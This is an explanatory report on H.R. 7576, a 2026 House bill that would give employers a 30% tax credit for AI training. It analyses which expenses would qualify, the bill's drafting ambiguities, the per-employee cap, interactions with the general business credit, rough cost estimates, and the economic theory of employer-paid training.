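# The AI Workforce Training Act: a proposed US tax credit for employers that train workers in AI

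## What does the bill propose, and what is a tax credit?

The *AI Workforce Training Act* (H.R. 7576), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give employers a tax credit for training their workers in artificial intelligence. The credit would equal 30% of what an employer spends on this training in a year, up to $2,500 for each employee trained. An employer would reach that cap after spending about $8,300 on one person. The credit would apply to tax years beginning after December 31, 2025, and the cap would rise with inflation from 2027.

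An employer would calculate the credit on its "qualified expenses," which include course fees, workers' wages while they attend training, and the cost of in-house training. The bill sets no requirements for an employer's size, industry or profits. The credit has no expiry date, so it would last until Congress removed it. An employer could claim it on everything it spends on qualifying training, including training it already buys every year. The Treasury would write the detailed rules, including rules against abuse.

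The start date does not depend on when the bill becomes law. If Congress passed the bill unchanged at the end of 2026, employers could claim the credit for courses their staff had finished months earlier.

### The sponsors and their reasons

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, introduced the bill with Mike Lawler, a Republican whose district lies just north of New York City. Gottheimer also co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI and the "innovation economy". His office describes it only as a House commission, but the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that works on labor issues, calls it the House Democratic Commission.

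In *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), an announcement from his office, Rep. Josh Gottheimer argued for the credit on the grounds that AI is already changing how people work, that the change will get faster, and that "we can't let the American worker get left behind". He also said training would raise productivity and help the country keep its lead in AI. In the same announcement, Lawler spoke of preparing workers to compete for well-paid technology jobs in the United States.

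The Office of Rep. Mike Lawler's *Lawler, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Effort to Empower Workers* (2026) gives the bill a more defensive aim, describing it as a way to "safeguard American workers and businesses from being displaced" by AI. The bill's terms only loosely match that aim. An employer could claim the credit for any employee, whether or not AI threatens that person's job, and would not have to keep or promote the people it trained, or raise their pay. People who have already lost their jobs have no employer to claim the credit for them.

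The sponsors introduced the bill, H.R. 7576, on February 13, 2026, the date given in its official text and in the Congressional Record (2026), the official journal of proceedings in Congress. They announced it the following Wednesday, February 18. Fox Business, in *Bipartisan bill looks to prepare workforce for AI future*, and the government-technology publication MeriTalk worked from that announcement and reported Wednesday as the date of introduction.

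The proposal followed other bills on AI and work. FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach* lists several from the end of 2025, including one to help federal agencies recruit AI specialists and others to have the government study how AI is affecting employment. Those bills dealt with the government's own hiring and research, while Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would give employers a tax credit.

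### How a credit differs from a deduction

A tax credit is an amount that a business subtracts from the tax it owes. It lowers the tax bill "dollar-for-dollar", according to *Tax credits for individuals* (2026), a guide from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. A business subtracts a tax deduction from its taxable income instead, so it saves only the deduction multiplied by its tax rate.

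Corporations pay federal income tax at 21%. A $1,000 deduction lowers a corporation's taxable income by $1,000, which lowers its tax by $210. A $1,000 credit lowers its tax by the full $1,000.

Now suppose the corporation spends that $1,000 on AI training. Under current law, it would normally deduct the full cost and save $210. Under the bill, it would get a 30% credit, or $300, and could deduct only the $700 that the credit does not cover, which would save another $147 at the 21% rate. The total saving would be $447. That is $237 more than under current law, and the increase equals just under 24% of the cost of the training. This assumes that the corporation owes enough tax to use the credit and has not reached the cap.

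### What employers can already deduct

The existing deduction comes from section 162 of the tax code, *Trade or business expenses*, which lets a business deduct the "ordinary and necessary" costs of carrying on its trade, including reasonable salaries. The IRS's tax guide for small businesses defines an ordinary expense as one that is common and accepted in the field, while a necessary expense only has to be helpful and appropriate. The guide also lists education expenses as deductible. Wages for hours spent in a classroom are deductible like other reasonable pay.

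There was once some doubt about whether businesses could deduct the full cost of training immediately. Tax law lets a business deduct its running costs at once, but it must "capitalize" investments, which means recording the cost as an asset and not deducting all of it in the first year. Training has features of both, since a worker who learns a skill this year goes on using it in later years. In *INDOPCO v. Commissioner* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a company had to capitalize the legal and professional fees it had paid in a friendly merger because they had brought it significant long-term benefits. On a broad reading, the same reasoning could have applied to training.

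The IRS rejected that reading in *Rev. Rul. 96-62* (1996), a formal statement of how the agency interprets the law. The ruling confirms that training costs are generally deductible "even though they may have some future benefit", including the cost of trainers and of routine updates to training materials. It makes an exception for the unusual case in which an employer trains people mainly to gain future benefits well beyond those of ordinary training. Its example is a court case about an electric utility that trained employees to run a new nuclear power plant. The utility had to capitalize those costs because the court treated them much like the costs of starting a new business. In the same case, the court allowed a deduction for training employees to operate new equipment in an existing business.

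Most AI training looks more like training workers to use new equipment than training them to run a new power plant. An accounting firm that teaches its staff to use AI tools, for example, stays in the same business. A company that trained people to enter a wholly new line of business might find it harder to deduct the cost, but few employers are likely to do that. The IRS repeated its general view of training costs in a later ruling on the costs of obtaining quality certification.

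Employers can already deduct the cost of training in the year they pay it. The default rule for equipment is less generous, since a business spreads that cost over the years it uses the equipment. In practice the gap is narrower, because the IRS also lets a business choose to deduct equipment costs at once, generally up to $2.5 million for 2025. Supporters of H.R. 7576 therefore have to argue that the existing tax relief for training is too small.

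### The general business credit

The new credit would join the general business credit, the pool of federal business credits under section 38 of the tax code. The Congressional Research Service's *The General Business Credit* (2026) counts 41 credits in the pool. A business calculates each credit under that credit's rules, then adds them together. For corporations, the research credit costs the government the most, followed by the credit for low-income housing. Many of the others concern energy. H.R. 7576 would add AI training as the 42nd item on the list. Its position matters a little because businesses use up their credits in the order the law lists them, so they would use the training credit last.

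The pool is nonrefundable, which means its credits can reduce a tax bill, but the government does not pay them out in cash to a business that owes no tax. Oklahoma State University Extension's *Tax Credit* gives an example of a refundable credit, in which someone who owes $500 and has a $700 credit gets $200 back. If the credit were nonrefundable, that person would owe no tax but get no money back.

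An employer may be able to apply the unused part of the credit to another year's tax. For example, a small corporation that owes $200 in tax and has earned a $300 training credit would pay no tax that year and have $100 of credit left over. According to the Congressional Research Service, a business can generally carry unused credit back one year, to reclaim tax it has already paid, or forward for up to 20 years. A yearly limit also prevents businesses with larger tax bills from using these credits to cancel all of their tax.

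A young company that is losing money would thus get no value from the credit until it made its first taxable profits. An employer that never owes income tax, such as a public school district, would never benefit. In the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, Congress let tax-exempt organizations and state and local governments take certain clean energy credits as cash, and let other businesses sell such credits to companies that can use them. H.R. 7576 contains neither option.

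### The outreach campaign and its reports

The second half of the bill would require the secretaries of the Treasury, Labor and Commerce to start a joint public campaign within 180 days of enactment to promote the credit to employers. They would publish information about it and hold webinars for businesses. They would also distribute material in several languages through trade associations, small business development centers and workforce boards, the local bodies that oversee public job-training money. The bill provides no separate funding for the campaign.

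The sponsors describe the campaign slightly more broadly than the bill does. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer says it would help businesses, especially small ones, learn about the credit and how to access AI training resources. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives requires the departments only to promote the credit. They would not have to help an employer find a suitable course or judge its quality.

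Within 360 days of enactment, and every year after that, the three secretaries would report to Congress on the campaign and on "any measurable outcomes of such campaign". A report that counted only webinars, attendance and leaflets would probably meet this requirement, though a more ambitious one might add the number of employers that claimed the credit. The bill does not require anyone to find out whether employers trained more people because of the credit, or what happened to the workers' pay or jobs. The number of claims would not show whether training had increased, because employers that had always paid for training would claim the credit too. To measure the increase, the departments would need to estimate how much training employers would have provided without the credit.

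### How a tax bill becomes law

The Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to begin in the House of Representatives. House rules send bills that change the tax code to the Committee on Ways and Means. If the committee approves a bill, it sends the bill to the full House for a vote. The Senate must then pass the same text, normally after its own Finance Committee has considered it, before the president can sign it into law.

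The House referred H.R. 7576 to the Committee on Ways and Means alone on the day Gottheimer and Lawler introduced it, according to the Congressional Record, even though the bill would give duties to the Labor and Commerce departments. Three other bills to amend the tax code, on school bonds, housing costs and the taxation of collectible cars, were referred the same way that day. A separate bill for workers in industries that new technologies are likely to affect went to the Committee on Education and Workforce. The sponsors' choice of a tax credit over a grant or a training program therefore determined which committee would consider their idea first.

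Most bills that reach Ways and Means compete with many others for the committee's time. The Congressional Record for February 20, a week later, lists two bills that the committee had amended and sent to the full House, one on scannable codes for paper tax returns and the other on self-employment assistance. H.R. 7576 would need the same committee approval to advance by the usual route.

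## Which training costs would count?

The size of an employer's claim would depend on what the bill counts as a qualified expense. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, proposed section 45BB(c) of the tax code lists three kinds of cost:

- (A) expenses "required for the enrollment or attendance" of an employee at an accredited AI training program
- (B) the employee's wages while attending
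- (C) "any expenses related to developing or providing in-house" AI training for an employee

The accredited programs in item (A) include workshops, certificate programs, and courses on prompt engineering (writing effective instructions for AI systems), data literacy, the fundamentals of machine learning, or AI ethics. The word "required" clearly covers tuition and compulsory textbooks. It might also cover a flight and hotel room for a course in another city, since the employee could not attend without them, but the bill does not mention travel.

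"Accredited" comes before the examples and most naturally applies to all of them, so a half-day workshop on prompt engineering would need accreditation too. An employer could argue that the list makes such workshops eligible without accreditation, but that reading fits the grammar less well.

Item (C) is much looser. In-house training does not have to be accredited, last a minimum time, end in a test or lead to a credential. A manager who spends half an hour showing colleagues how to use a chatbot is arguably providing in-house training. The bill also does not define "in-house", which could mean that the employer's own staff teach the course, that it takes place on the employer's premises, or that only the employer's workers can attend. Under either of the last two meanings, an employer could count the fee for hiring an unaccredited training company to teach its workers in its meeting room,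 but not the fee for sending them to the same training company's public course across town.

The bill does not define "artificial intelligence" either. A class on reading charts and cleaning up spreadsheets could count as data literacy training even if it never covered AI. A class on new accounting software might qualify because one hour of it covers the software's AI assistant. The employer would have to decide whether to count the cost of the whole class or only that hour.

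### How the bill defines wages

For item (B), the bill uses the definition of wages in section 3306(b), part of the federal unemployment tax law. The *Internal Revenue Code* defines wages there as "all remuneration for employment", including the cash value of benefits, but makes a long list of exceptions, including many employer payments into pension and health plans. The credit would therefore cover salaries and hourly pay, but not the full cost of employing someone.

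One of the exceptions caps the wages that count for the unemployment tax at the first $7,000 an employer pays a worker in a calendar year. The bill does not apply this cap to the credit. If it did, a worker earning $70,000 a year would reach the cap in early February, and the employer could not count any of that worker's wages for a course in March.

The definition also leaves out educational benefits that a worker can receive tax-free, which include most course fees paid by an employer. One of these tax exemptions has a limit of $5,250, but amounts above it may be exempt under other rules, according to the IRS's *Updates to frequently asked questions about educational assistance programs*. An employer that counted a course fee under item (A) therefore usually could not count it again as wages.

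The borrowed definition of wages would exclude some workers' pay. It covers only pay for "employment", and section 3306 excludes several kinds of work from that term, including work on small farms, work for a spouse, and railroad jobs covered by a separate unemployment insurance system. Read literally, the bill would let a freight railroad count course fees for its dispatchers but not their pay for the hours in class. The same would be true for a foreign citizen working in an American company's office in India, since the bill does not limit the other two items to workers in the United States.

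### The faulty cross-reference

Item (B) covers wages paid while an employee attends "a program, workshop, or course described in paragraph (1)", but paragraph (1) is the entire list, including item (B) itself. The drafters probably meant to refer to one of the other items. A draft stamped December 18, 2025, eight weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the same wording, so the mistake was not a last-minute one.

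On a narrow reading, the reference means only item (A), so wages count only when the employee attends an accredited program. The wording supports this reading, since "program, workshop, or course" repeats the terms of item (A), while item (C) uses only the word "training". On a broad, literal reading, the reference covers all of paragraph (1), including item (C). An in-house course is a course, so the wages of employees attending one count too.

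An employer could also try to claim those wages under item (C), as expenses "related to" providing the training. That argument is weaker, because the drafters would hardly have needed a separate item for trainees' wages at in-house courses if item (C) already covered them. Instructors' pay, however, fits item (C) on any reading.

The two readings can produce very different claims. Suppose a company puts 20 workers, each paid $50 an hour, through a 16-hour in-house course, and spends $4,000 on the instructor and materials. Their wages for those hours come to $16,000. The company would have $4,000 in qualified expenses if wages don't count, as on the narrow reading, and $20,000 if they do.

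The choice of reading also affects how much accreditation would matter. Under the narrow reading, employers could count workers' pay, often the largest cost of training, for an accredited course but not for the same material taught in-house. Under the broad reading, employers would have little reason to look for an accredited course. Congress could settle the question by changing a few words.

### Who accredits AI courses?

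Accreditation normally means an outside body has checked a program, or the organization running it, against a published standard. The bill names neither a body nor a standard. The established accreditors working on AI in 2026 mostly assess things other than the short courses in the bill's examples.

ABET, which accredits university programs in computing and engineering, has been preparing criteria for degrees in AI and machine learning. One of its commissions approved the criteria in July, according to CSAB (2026), a computing organization that works with ABET. A final vote is due on November 6, and the start date is fall 2027. The criteria would help an employer that paid for a whole degree, but not one that wanted a two-day course.

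The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) is closer to what employers would need, but ANAB's *Artificial Intelligence* lists AI accreditation only for organizations that certify companies' AI management systems or certify people. ANAB separately accredits certificate programs under ANSI/ASTM E2659, one of several standards listed in ANSI's *Transformational Change in 529 Plans*. An AI certificate program with that accreditation would probably be the safest choice under item (A).

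A course is not accredited just because it prepares workers for an accredited certification. CompTIA, a large provider of technology training and certifications, has announced that ANAB accredited SecAI+, its certification in AI and cybersecurity. ANAB's approval concerns the quality and impartiality of the certification, so an employer that paid for a preparatory course would still have to show that the course itself was accredited. It is doubtful whether a fee for the exam alone would count as a cost of attending a training program.

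Employers could also have trouble telling which accreditors to trust. ANAB says it has no affiliation with an organization called AQAI and directs readers to its own directory to check who holds ANAB accreditation. But an employer could not use that directory to find out whether another organization's approval satisfied the bill.

Congress dealt with a similar problem in 2025, when it let families spend money from 529 plans, which are tax-favored education savings accounts, on job credentials. The amended law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§529 Qualified Tuition Programs*, names three accrediting organizations and accepts programs on certain state and veterans' lists. It also lets the Treasury recognize more credentials after consulting the Labor Department. H.R. 7576 could have used this definition, and a rival bill, the Investing in American Workers Act, also relies on recognized credentials,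 according to MeriTalk. But official lists take time to update, and many useful AI courses are too new or too short to be on one.

### Could the Labor Department's framework serve as a standard?

The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) published an AI Literacy Framework on February 13, 2026, the day the sponsors introduced the bill. The department describes it as "voluntary guidance" to help people evaluate and design training. The law firm Fisher Phillips confirms in *Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers* that the framework creates no new legal requirements.

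The framework defines AI literacy as basic skills for using and evaluating AI responsibly, with an emphasis on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It recommends five content areas: how AI works, what people use it for, how to direct it, how to evaluate its output, and how to use it responsibly. The U.S. Department of Labor adds seven principles for teaching them, such as hands-on practice and examples from the worker's own industry.

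The Treasury could use the five areas as a checklist. Requiring in-house training to cover at least some of them would exclude the spreadsheet class and give employers a document to plan from. But the framework sets no minimum hours, includes no test and has no process for approving courses. The department wants programs to be free to choose their own approach. It also calls this version a starting point that it will update regularly, so a tax rule tied to the framework would have to specify which version applied.

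The framework also covers only basic skills, while the bill's examples include machine learning fundamentals. The department notes that many jobs will require more advanced abilities, such as building AI systems. A checklist limited to literacy could exclude training for those jobs.

The framework recommends that workers learn by using AI in their everyday tasks, such as writing, research and scheduling. That may be a good way to learn, but it makes training hard to separate from ordinary work. If an employee spends an afternoon drafting real client letters with a chatbot while a colleague gives advice, the employer could describe the whole afternoon as in-house training. On the broad reading of the cross-reference, it could then claim the credit for wages it would have paid anyway.

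A more detailed standard may come later. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9334, Workforce for AI Trust Act* describes a bill that would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop a national framework of the tasks, knowledge and skills involved in AI work. The framework would help the Treasury decide which subjects count as AI training, though someone would still have to check the courses.

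### Six test cases

**A free webinar from a software vendor, watched on paid time,** has no fee to claim under item (A), so only the wages could count. They would not count under the narrow reading unless the webinar was accredited, which is unlikely. Under the broad reading, they might count if the webinar was in-house training. A public webinar hardly fits that description, but a private session for the employer's staff might.

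**A university certificate in machine learning** clearly covers an eligible subject, but the certificate program may need its own accreditation in addition to the university's. If the program qualifies, the employer could count the tuition and the employee's wages for any class held during paid hours, under both readings of the cross-reference. If the employee studied in the evenings without pay, there would be no wages to claim.

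If a company's engineers build an internal course, their pay for writing and teaching it counts under item (C). If they also did other work, the company would have to divide their pay between that work and the course, and the bill has no rule for doing so. Whether the pay of the employees taking the course counts depends on the cross-reference.

If a company bought a chatbot subscription for an in-house class and canceled it afterward, the cost would very probably count, but most companies would keep the subscription. Suppose a company pays $240 a year for each of 500 workers, who use the chatbot in a two-hour class and then in their jobs for the rest of the year. The whole $120,000 is arguably "related to" the training, though only a small part pays for use in class. Without a Treasury rule, some employers would claim all of it.

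The cost of training a self-employed contractor would not count, because every item in the list refers to an employee of the business claiming the credit. A sole proprietor could not claim the cost of her own course either, since she is not her own employee. But a contractor's fee for *teaching* an in-house course would count, because item (C) does not require the instructor to be an employee.

**A worker trained and then laid off.** Training costs that meet the other conditions would count even if the employer lays the worker off the following week and gives the job to an AI system. The bill has no provision for taking the credit back.

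### What the Treasury could decide

The bill would leave most of the open questions to the Treasury, which would have to issue whatever rules "may be necessary or appropriate". Section 529 gives the Treasury similar powers, but in that case Congress had already written a detailed definition to work from.

The Treasury could name acceptable accreditors, define in-house training, decide how to interpret the cross-reference, and require employers to keep attendance records. It could also write rules for dividing the cost of software between training and ordinary use. Its power to prevent abuse would probably let it act against a company that paid an inflated course fee to its own subsidiary or claimed a week at a resort as an AI workshop.

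The bill sets no deadline for the rules on which training costs count. Because the credit would apply from the 2026 tax year, employers might have to file their first claims before the rules existed. Cautious employers might leave out doubtful costs that others claimed in full.

The Treasury would have much less freedom to add limits that Congress left out. For example, a regulation requiring accreditation for in-house courses would conflict with the words "any expenses" in item (C), and an employer could challenge it in court. The same applies to a limit on firm size, a cap on trainees' pay, or a requirement to keep employing them.

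The bill has no pay ceiling, so the credit would favor highly paid staff. An executive on $1 million a year earns about $480 an hour, so her employer would reach the yearly cap on her wages alone after just over 17 hours in an eligible course. For a worker on $20 an hour, that would take more than 400 hours. The bill also has no limits on employer size or industry, so the largest AI developers could claim the credit for teaching machine learning to their engineers.

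## How much would an employer receive, and what would it cost the government?

An employer's gain from the 30% credit would depend on its training spending, its tax rate, and how much tax it owed.

Take a company that sends 200 employees on a course that qualifies for the credit. The fee is $1,200 per person, and the course takes up 20 paid hours at $40 an hour. For each employee:

- wages during the course are 20 × $40 = $800
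- qualified expenses are $1,200 + $800 = $2,000
- the credit is 30% × $2,000 = $600

The company spends $400,000 training the 200 employees and earns a credit of $120,000. That is $600 per employee, so the $2,500 cap doesn't reduce the credit.

### What the company would gain after tax

The company would not end up $120,000 better off, because it could no longer deduct the part of the cost that the credit covers. It could deduct only $1,400 of the $2,000 it spends on each employee. At the 21% corporate tax rate, the figures per employee are:

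| | Current law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Amount deducted | $2,000 | $1,400 |
| Tax saved by the deduction | $420 | $294 |
| Credit | $0 | $600 |
| Total tax saved | $420 | $894 |
| Cost after tax | $1,580 | $1,106 |

The bill would save the company an extra $474 per employee, or 23.7% of the cost of the training. For all 200 employees, it would save an extra $94,800. A quicker way to calculate the saving per employee is to multiply the credit by one minus the tax rate ($600 × 0.79 = $474).

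The gain shrinks as the employer's tax rate rises, because the lost deduction is worth more at a higher rate. The owner of an unincorporated business would gain $378 per employee at the top individual rate of 37%, and $528 at the 12% rate.

A similar rule applies to equipment. Suppose an employer buys $10,000 of computers solely for in-house AI classes and the Treasury accepts the cost as a qualified expense. The credit would be $3,000, and the employer could write off only the remaining $7,000 against its income.

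The bill is more lenient about other credits. It blocks a second credit only for the $600 that the training credit covers, so the other $1,400 could still count toward another federal credit if it met that credit's conditions. A software company whose engineers build a new training tool might try to claim the research credit on much of their pay too. The existing credit for paid family and medical leave is stricter. An employer cannot claim it on wages already used to calculate another credit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Employer Tax Credit for Paid Family and Medical Leave*.

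### Two ways to read the cap

The credit for one employee reaches the $2,500 cap when the employer spends $8,333 on training ($2,500 ÷ 0.30). An employer that spent $20,000 on a single trainee would still get $2,500, or 12.5% of the cost.

Some states have offered credits at higher rates. *Worker Training Tax Credit* (Fitzpayne and Pollack, 2018), a proposal from the Aspen Institute, a research organization, lists a Mississippi credit of 50% with the same $2,500 cap, which an employer reached after spending $5,000 on a worker. Rhode Island's credit also paid 50%, up to $5,000 per employee.

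It is less clear how the federal cap would work when an employer spends different amounts on different workers. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the employer's credit for the year "shall not exceed $2,500 for each employee" on whom it spends training money. This could mean a separate limit for each worker, or one pooled limit for the employer, equal to $2,500 times the number of workers trained.

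Suppose an employer puts one engineer through a $30,000 program and sends nine other employees to $200 workshops. It spends $31,800 in total.

With a separate limit for each worker, the employer would receive the maximum of $2,500 for the engineer's training, because 30% of $30,000 is $9,000, which is over the limit. It would also receive $60 for each of the nine workshops, or $540, for a total credit of $3,040.

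With a pooled limit, the employer's credit would be 30% of the whole $31,800, or $9,540. This is below its limit of $25,000 (10 × $2,500), so it could claim the full amount, more than three times as much.

The wording slightly favors the pooled limit, since it restricts the total credit "for any taxpayer" rather than the credit for each worker's training. But the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer describes the credit as "up to $2,500 per employee per year", which most people would read as a limit for each worker.

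A pooled limit would also be easy to exploit. An employer that trained only the engineer would get $2,500. Adding three $200 workshops would raise its limit to $10,000 and its credit to $9,180, a gain of $6,680 for $600 in spending.

Separate limits would avoid this problem but create more paperwork. Employers would have to track spending on each worker and divide the cost of an in-house course among the people who took it, for example equally or by hours attended. The bill provides no method for dividing the cost, so the Treasury would probably have to choose one.

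### The yearly limit on business credits

Under the yearly limit in section 38(c), a corporation can use its general business credits to cancel the first $25,000 of its income tax and 75% of the rest.

Suppose the company with 200 trainees owes $125,000 in tax after losing part of its deduction, owes no minimum tax, and has no other credits. The most credit it could use that year is $25,000 + 75% × $100,000 = $100,000. It would use $100,000 of its $120,000 credit, pay the remaining $25,000 in tax, and have $20,000 of credit left over. To use the whole credit in one year, it would need a tax bill of at least $151,667.

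Under current law, the same company would owe $99,800, because it could deduct the full cost of the training. The bill would save it $74,800 in the first year. If it later used the remaining $20,000, its total gain would reach the $94,800 calculated above.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the 25% that a corporation cannot cancel applies to its regular tax above $25,000. The current statute, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *General Business Credit*, instead applies the 25% to net income tax, which also includes any minimum tax. The difference affects only corporations that owe the minimum tax, so the example company gets the same result either way.

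Other credits would reduce how much of this one the company could use in a year. If it also had a $50,000 research credit, it would use that first and could then use only $50,000 of its training credit. It would have to save the other $70,000 for a later year.

The limit can be much tighter for people who own unincorporated businesses. The training credit cannot reduce their tax below their "tentative minimum tax", a second calculation of tax that allows fewer deductions. An owner whose regular tax is $60,000 and whose tentative minimum tax is $52,000 could use only $8,000 of training credit that year, even if she had earned a larger credit.

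Congress has exempted certain credits from this restriction, including the small-employer health insurance credit, but H.R. 7576 does not exempt the training credit. If it did, the same owner could use up to $51,250.

### Carrying unused credit to other years

If the example company earned the credit in 2026, it could use the leftover $20,000 only from 2027 to 2046. It could not use that amount to reclaim tax from 2025, because the Internal Revenue Code's *Carryback and carryforward of unused credits* bars a business from carrying a credit back to a year before that credit first applied. The company could carry unused credit from 2027 back to 2026 only if it had room left under the 2026 limit.

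If the company did not repeat the training, it would probably use the unused $20,000 in 2027. If it ran the same course every year and its tax bill stayed at $125,000, the unused credit would build up. In 2027 it would use the $20,000 from the year before, then $80,000 of that year's new credit, leaving $40,000 to carry forward. By the end of 2028 it would have $60,000 in unused credit.

Any credit still unused after 20 years would expire. The Congressional Research Service notes that businesses can deduct some expired credits from their income the following year, but H.R. 7576 does not add the training credit to the list of credits that qualify.

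### Employers that would get little or nothing

Employers that buy the same training could receive very different amounts. The table shows what would happen to the $120,000 credit from the example, assuming each employer has no other credits and owes no minimum tax.

| Employer | Credit used in 2026 | Credit left for later years |
|---|---|---|
| Corporation owing $200,000 in tax | $120,000 | $0 |
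| Corporation owing $125,000 in tax | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Corporation owing $20,000 in tax | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Start-up making a loss | $0 | $120,000 |
| Nonprofit that owes no income tax | $0 | None it could use |
| City government | $0 | None it could use |

**A start-up** would earn no interest on its credit while it waited for taxable profits. If it could not use the credit until 2031, the $120,000 would be worth about $94,000 in 2026 money, assuming 5% interest. It might also lose $120,000 of deductions in 2026, leaving smaller losses to set against future profits. The bill does not make clear whether an employer would lose the deduction when it earned the credit or only when it used it. If the start-up lost the deduction at once and the credit then expired unused, it could be worse off than under current law.

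The *Investing in American Workers Act* (2025), a rival bill before the U.S. Congress, would let some small firms use their training credit against payroll tax instead, an option H.R. 7576 does not include.

**A nonprofit** would normally get nothing. For example, a nonprofit hospital that trained 200 nurses at $2,000 each would miss out on the $94,800 that a for-profit hospital could gain from the same training. The nonprofit pays payroll tax on its nurses' wages, but it could not use the credit against that tax.

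A public employer such as a city would get nothing from the credit, but a private contractor that trained its staff to do the city's work could claim it if the contractor owed income tax.

### Inflation and the retroactive start

The cap would rise with inflation from 2027, but the rate would stay at 30%. The IRS (2026) announced its 2027 inflation adjustments on November 5. The standard deduction for a single person will rise about 3%, from $16,100 to $16,600, according to *IRS unveils 2027 tax changes* (Higham, 2026). A similar increase would raise the training cap to roughly $2,580, which an employer would reach after spending about $8,600 on one worker.

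Because the credit would apply retroactively, the example company could gain the full $94,800 for a course it ran in March 2026 without expecting a credit. If the bill passed after the company had filed its 2026 tax return, the company would probably have to amend the return to claim the credit.

The start date depends on when the employer's tax year begins. A company that uses the calendar year could claim for that March course, but one whose tax year runs from July to June could claim only for training from July 2026 onward, because its tax year containing March 2026 began in July 2025.

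### Companies with the same owner

H.R. 7576 has no rule treating companies under common ownership as a single employer. Many tax credits have one, so that owners cannot get around a limit by splitting a business. If an employee worked for two sister companies and each paid $8,000 toward a $16,000 program, each could claim $2,400. Their combined $4,800 would be nearly twice the cap for a single employer.

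Existing law on business credits would not solve this problem. Section 38 makes related companies share the $25,000 of tax that a corporation can cancel in full, but it does not make them share the training cap. The Treasury could try to stop the arrangement under its power to prevent abuse.

The missing rule could also hurt companies acting in good faith. In many corporate groups, the parent company buys training for its subsidiaries' employees. Under a literal reading of the bill, the parent could not claim the credit because the trainees are not its employees, and the subsidiary could not claim it because it paid nothing. To get the credit, the group might have to charge each subsidiary for its share of the training.

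### What would it cost the government?

No official estimate of the bill's cost appears to exist as of early December 2026. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, but no full committee has approved H.R. 7576. For tax measures, the office must use figures from Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation.

An estimate can come earlier if a committee plans to take up a bill. In 2024, the House Committee on Ways and Means scheduled a session on a different workforce credit, for people who donate to training organizations. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9461, the "USA Workforce Investment Act"* (2024), dated two days before the session, includes a section on the expected revenue loss.

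There is no official figure, so the simple calculations below give only a sense of scale. They are not forecasts, and they assume that employers spend $2,000 on each worker, as in the example.

- If employers trained one million workers in a year, they would earn 1,000,000 × $600 = $600 million in credits.
- Because they would also lose deductions, the government would recover 21% of that amount, or $126 million, if all the employers were corporations that owed enough tax. The net cost would be $474 million.
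- At the same rate of training, ten years of credits would cost $6 billion before the lost deductions and $4.74 billion after them.

If employers instead trained ten million workers a year, every figure would be ten times as large. If they trained one million workers and spent enough on each to reach the cap, they would earn $2.5 billion in credits a year.

The actual cost to the government would depend mostly on how many workers employers claimed for, including those they would have trained anyway. It would also depend on how many of those employers owed enough tax to use the credit. A credit would cost the government nothing until the employer used it, so some of the cost of credits for training in 2026 would fall in later years.

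The bill's unclear wording makes its cost harder to estimate. The Congressional Budget Office bases its estimates on a bill as written, not on what Congress may have intended. If the Joint Committee did the same, it would have to decide whether employers could count wages paid during in-house courses. In the earlier example of a 16-hour in-house course for 20 workers, the company's credit would be $1,200 without those wages and $6,000 with them. A pooled cap would also raise the estimate, because employers could claim more for the workers whose training costs the most.

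Fitzpayne and Pollack proposed a narrower credit with a much lower estimated cost. They report that a 2018 economic model put the cost at about $146.5 million over ten years and predicted that businesses would spend 8.5% more on training. Under H.R. 7576, employers would earn $146.5 million in credits by spending $2,000 per worker to train about 244,000 workers.

Fitzpayne and Pollack's proposal would cost less partly because it is an incremental credit, which would pay an employer 20% of the amount by which its training costs exceeded its average over the previous three years. If the example company had spent an average of $300,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, and then spent $400,000, it would get 20% of the extra $100,000, or $20,000, compared with $120,000 under H.R. 7576. The proposal also excluded workers paid $120,000 or more and generally required the training to lead to a recognized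 credential.

H.R. 7576 would create a permanent tax credit but includes no tax increase or spending cut to cover its cost. Unless Congress found the money elsewhere, the credit would add to the federal deficit.

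## Why would the government pay employers to train their own workers?

A company that trains its staff expects to profit from their better work. The usual argument for having taxpayers share the cost is that some of the benefit goes to the workers and to whoever employs them next. An employer that ignores those benefits will train too little. The size of the shortfall depends on the kind of skill and on how much pay rises after training.

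### General and specific skills

The economist Gary Becker worked out the basic theory in the 1960s. *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) defined general training as training useful in many firms besides the one providing it. He gave the example of a machinist who learns the trade in the army and can then use it in steel or aircraft firms. Specific skills, by contrast, raise a worker's output only in her current job.

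Becker assumed a competitive labor market, in which employers bid for workers until each worker's pay equals the value of what she produces. Suppose a $2,400 course raises a worker's output by $3,000 over the following years. If the skill is general, other employers will offer her up to $3,000 more, and her own employer must match them or lose her. In both cases her employer recovers none of the course's cost, so it would provide the course only if someone else paid.

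In Becker's theory, the worker pays for the training because the whole $3,000 goes to her. She usually pays by accepting lower wages while she learns. Her wage during training equals what she could have produced by working full time, minus the cost of the training, including her lost working time.

Other employers have no reason to pay a worker more for a specific skill, such as using her company's own inventory system. Her employer can therefore earn back the cost of teaching it and will pay at least part of that cost.

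On this theory, a subsidy may be unnecessary. Workers would buy the right amount of general training as long as they could afford it, and if they couldn't, better loans might help more than payments to employers.

### Why employers pay for general skills anyway

In practice, employers often pay for general training. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999), a survey of research on training, describes American temporary-work agencies that taught typing and basic computer skills for free. Most large agencies offered the lessons to anyone willing, and trainees did not have to work for the agency afterward. German apprentices follow a set curriculum and take an outside exam, so their skills are largely general. Yet training them cost the largest firms about 7,500 marks per apprentice in 1991, by a conservative estimate.

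Acemoglu and Pischke's explanation is that training often raises output by more than it raises pay. If the worker in the example produces $3,000 more but her pay rises by only $1,000, her employer keeps $2,000 and would pay for any course that costs less than that.

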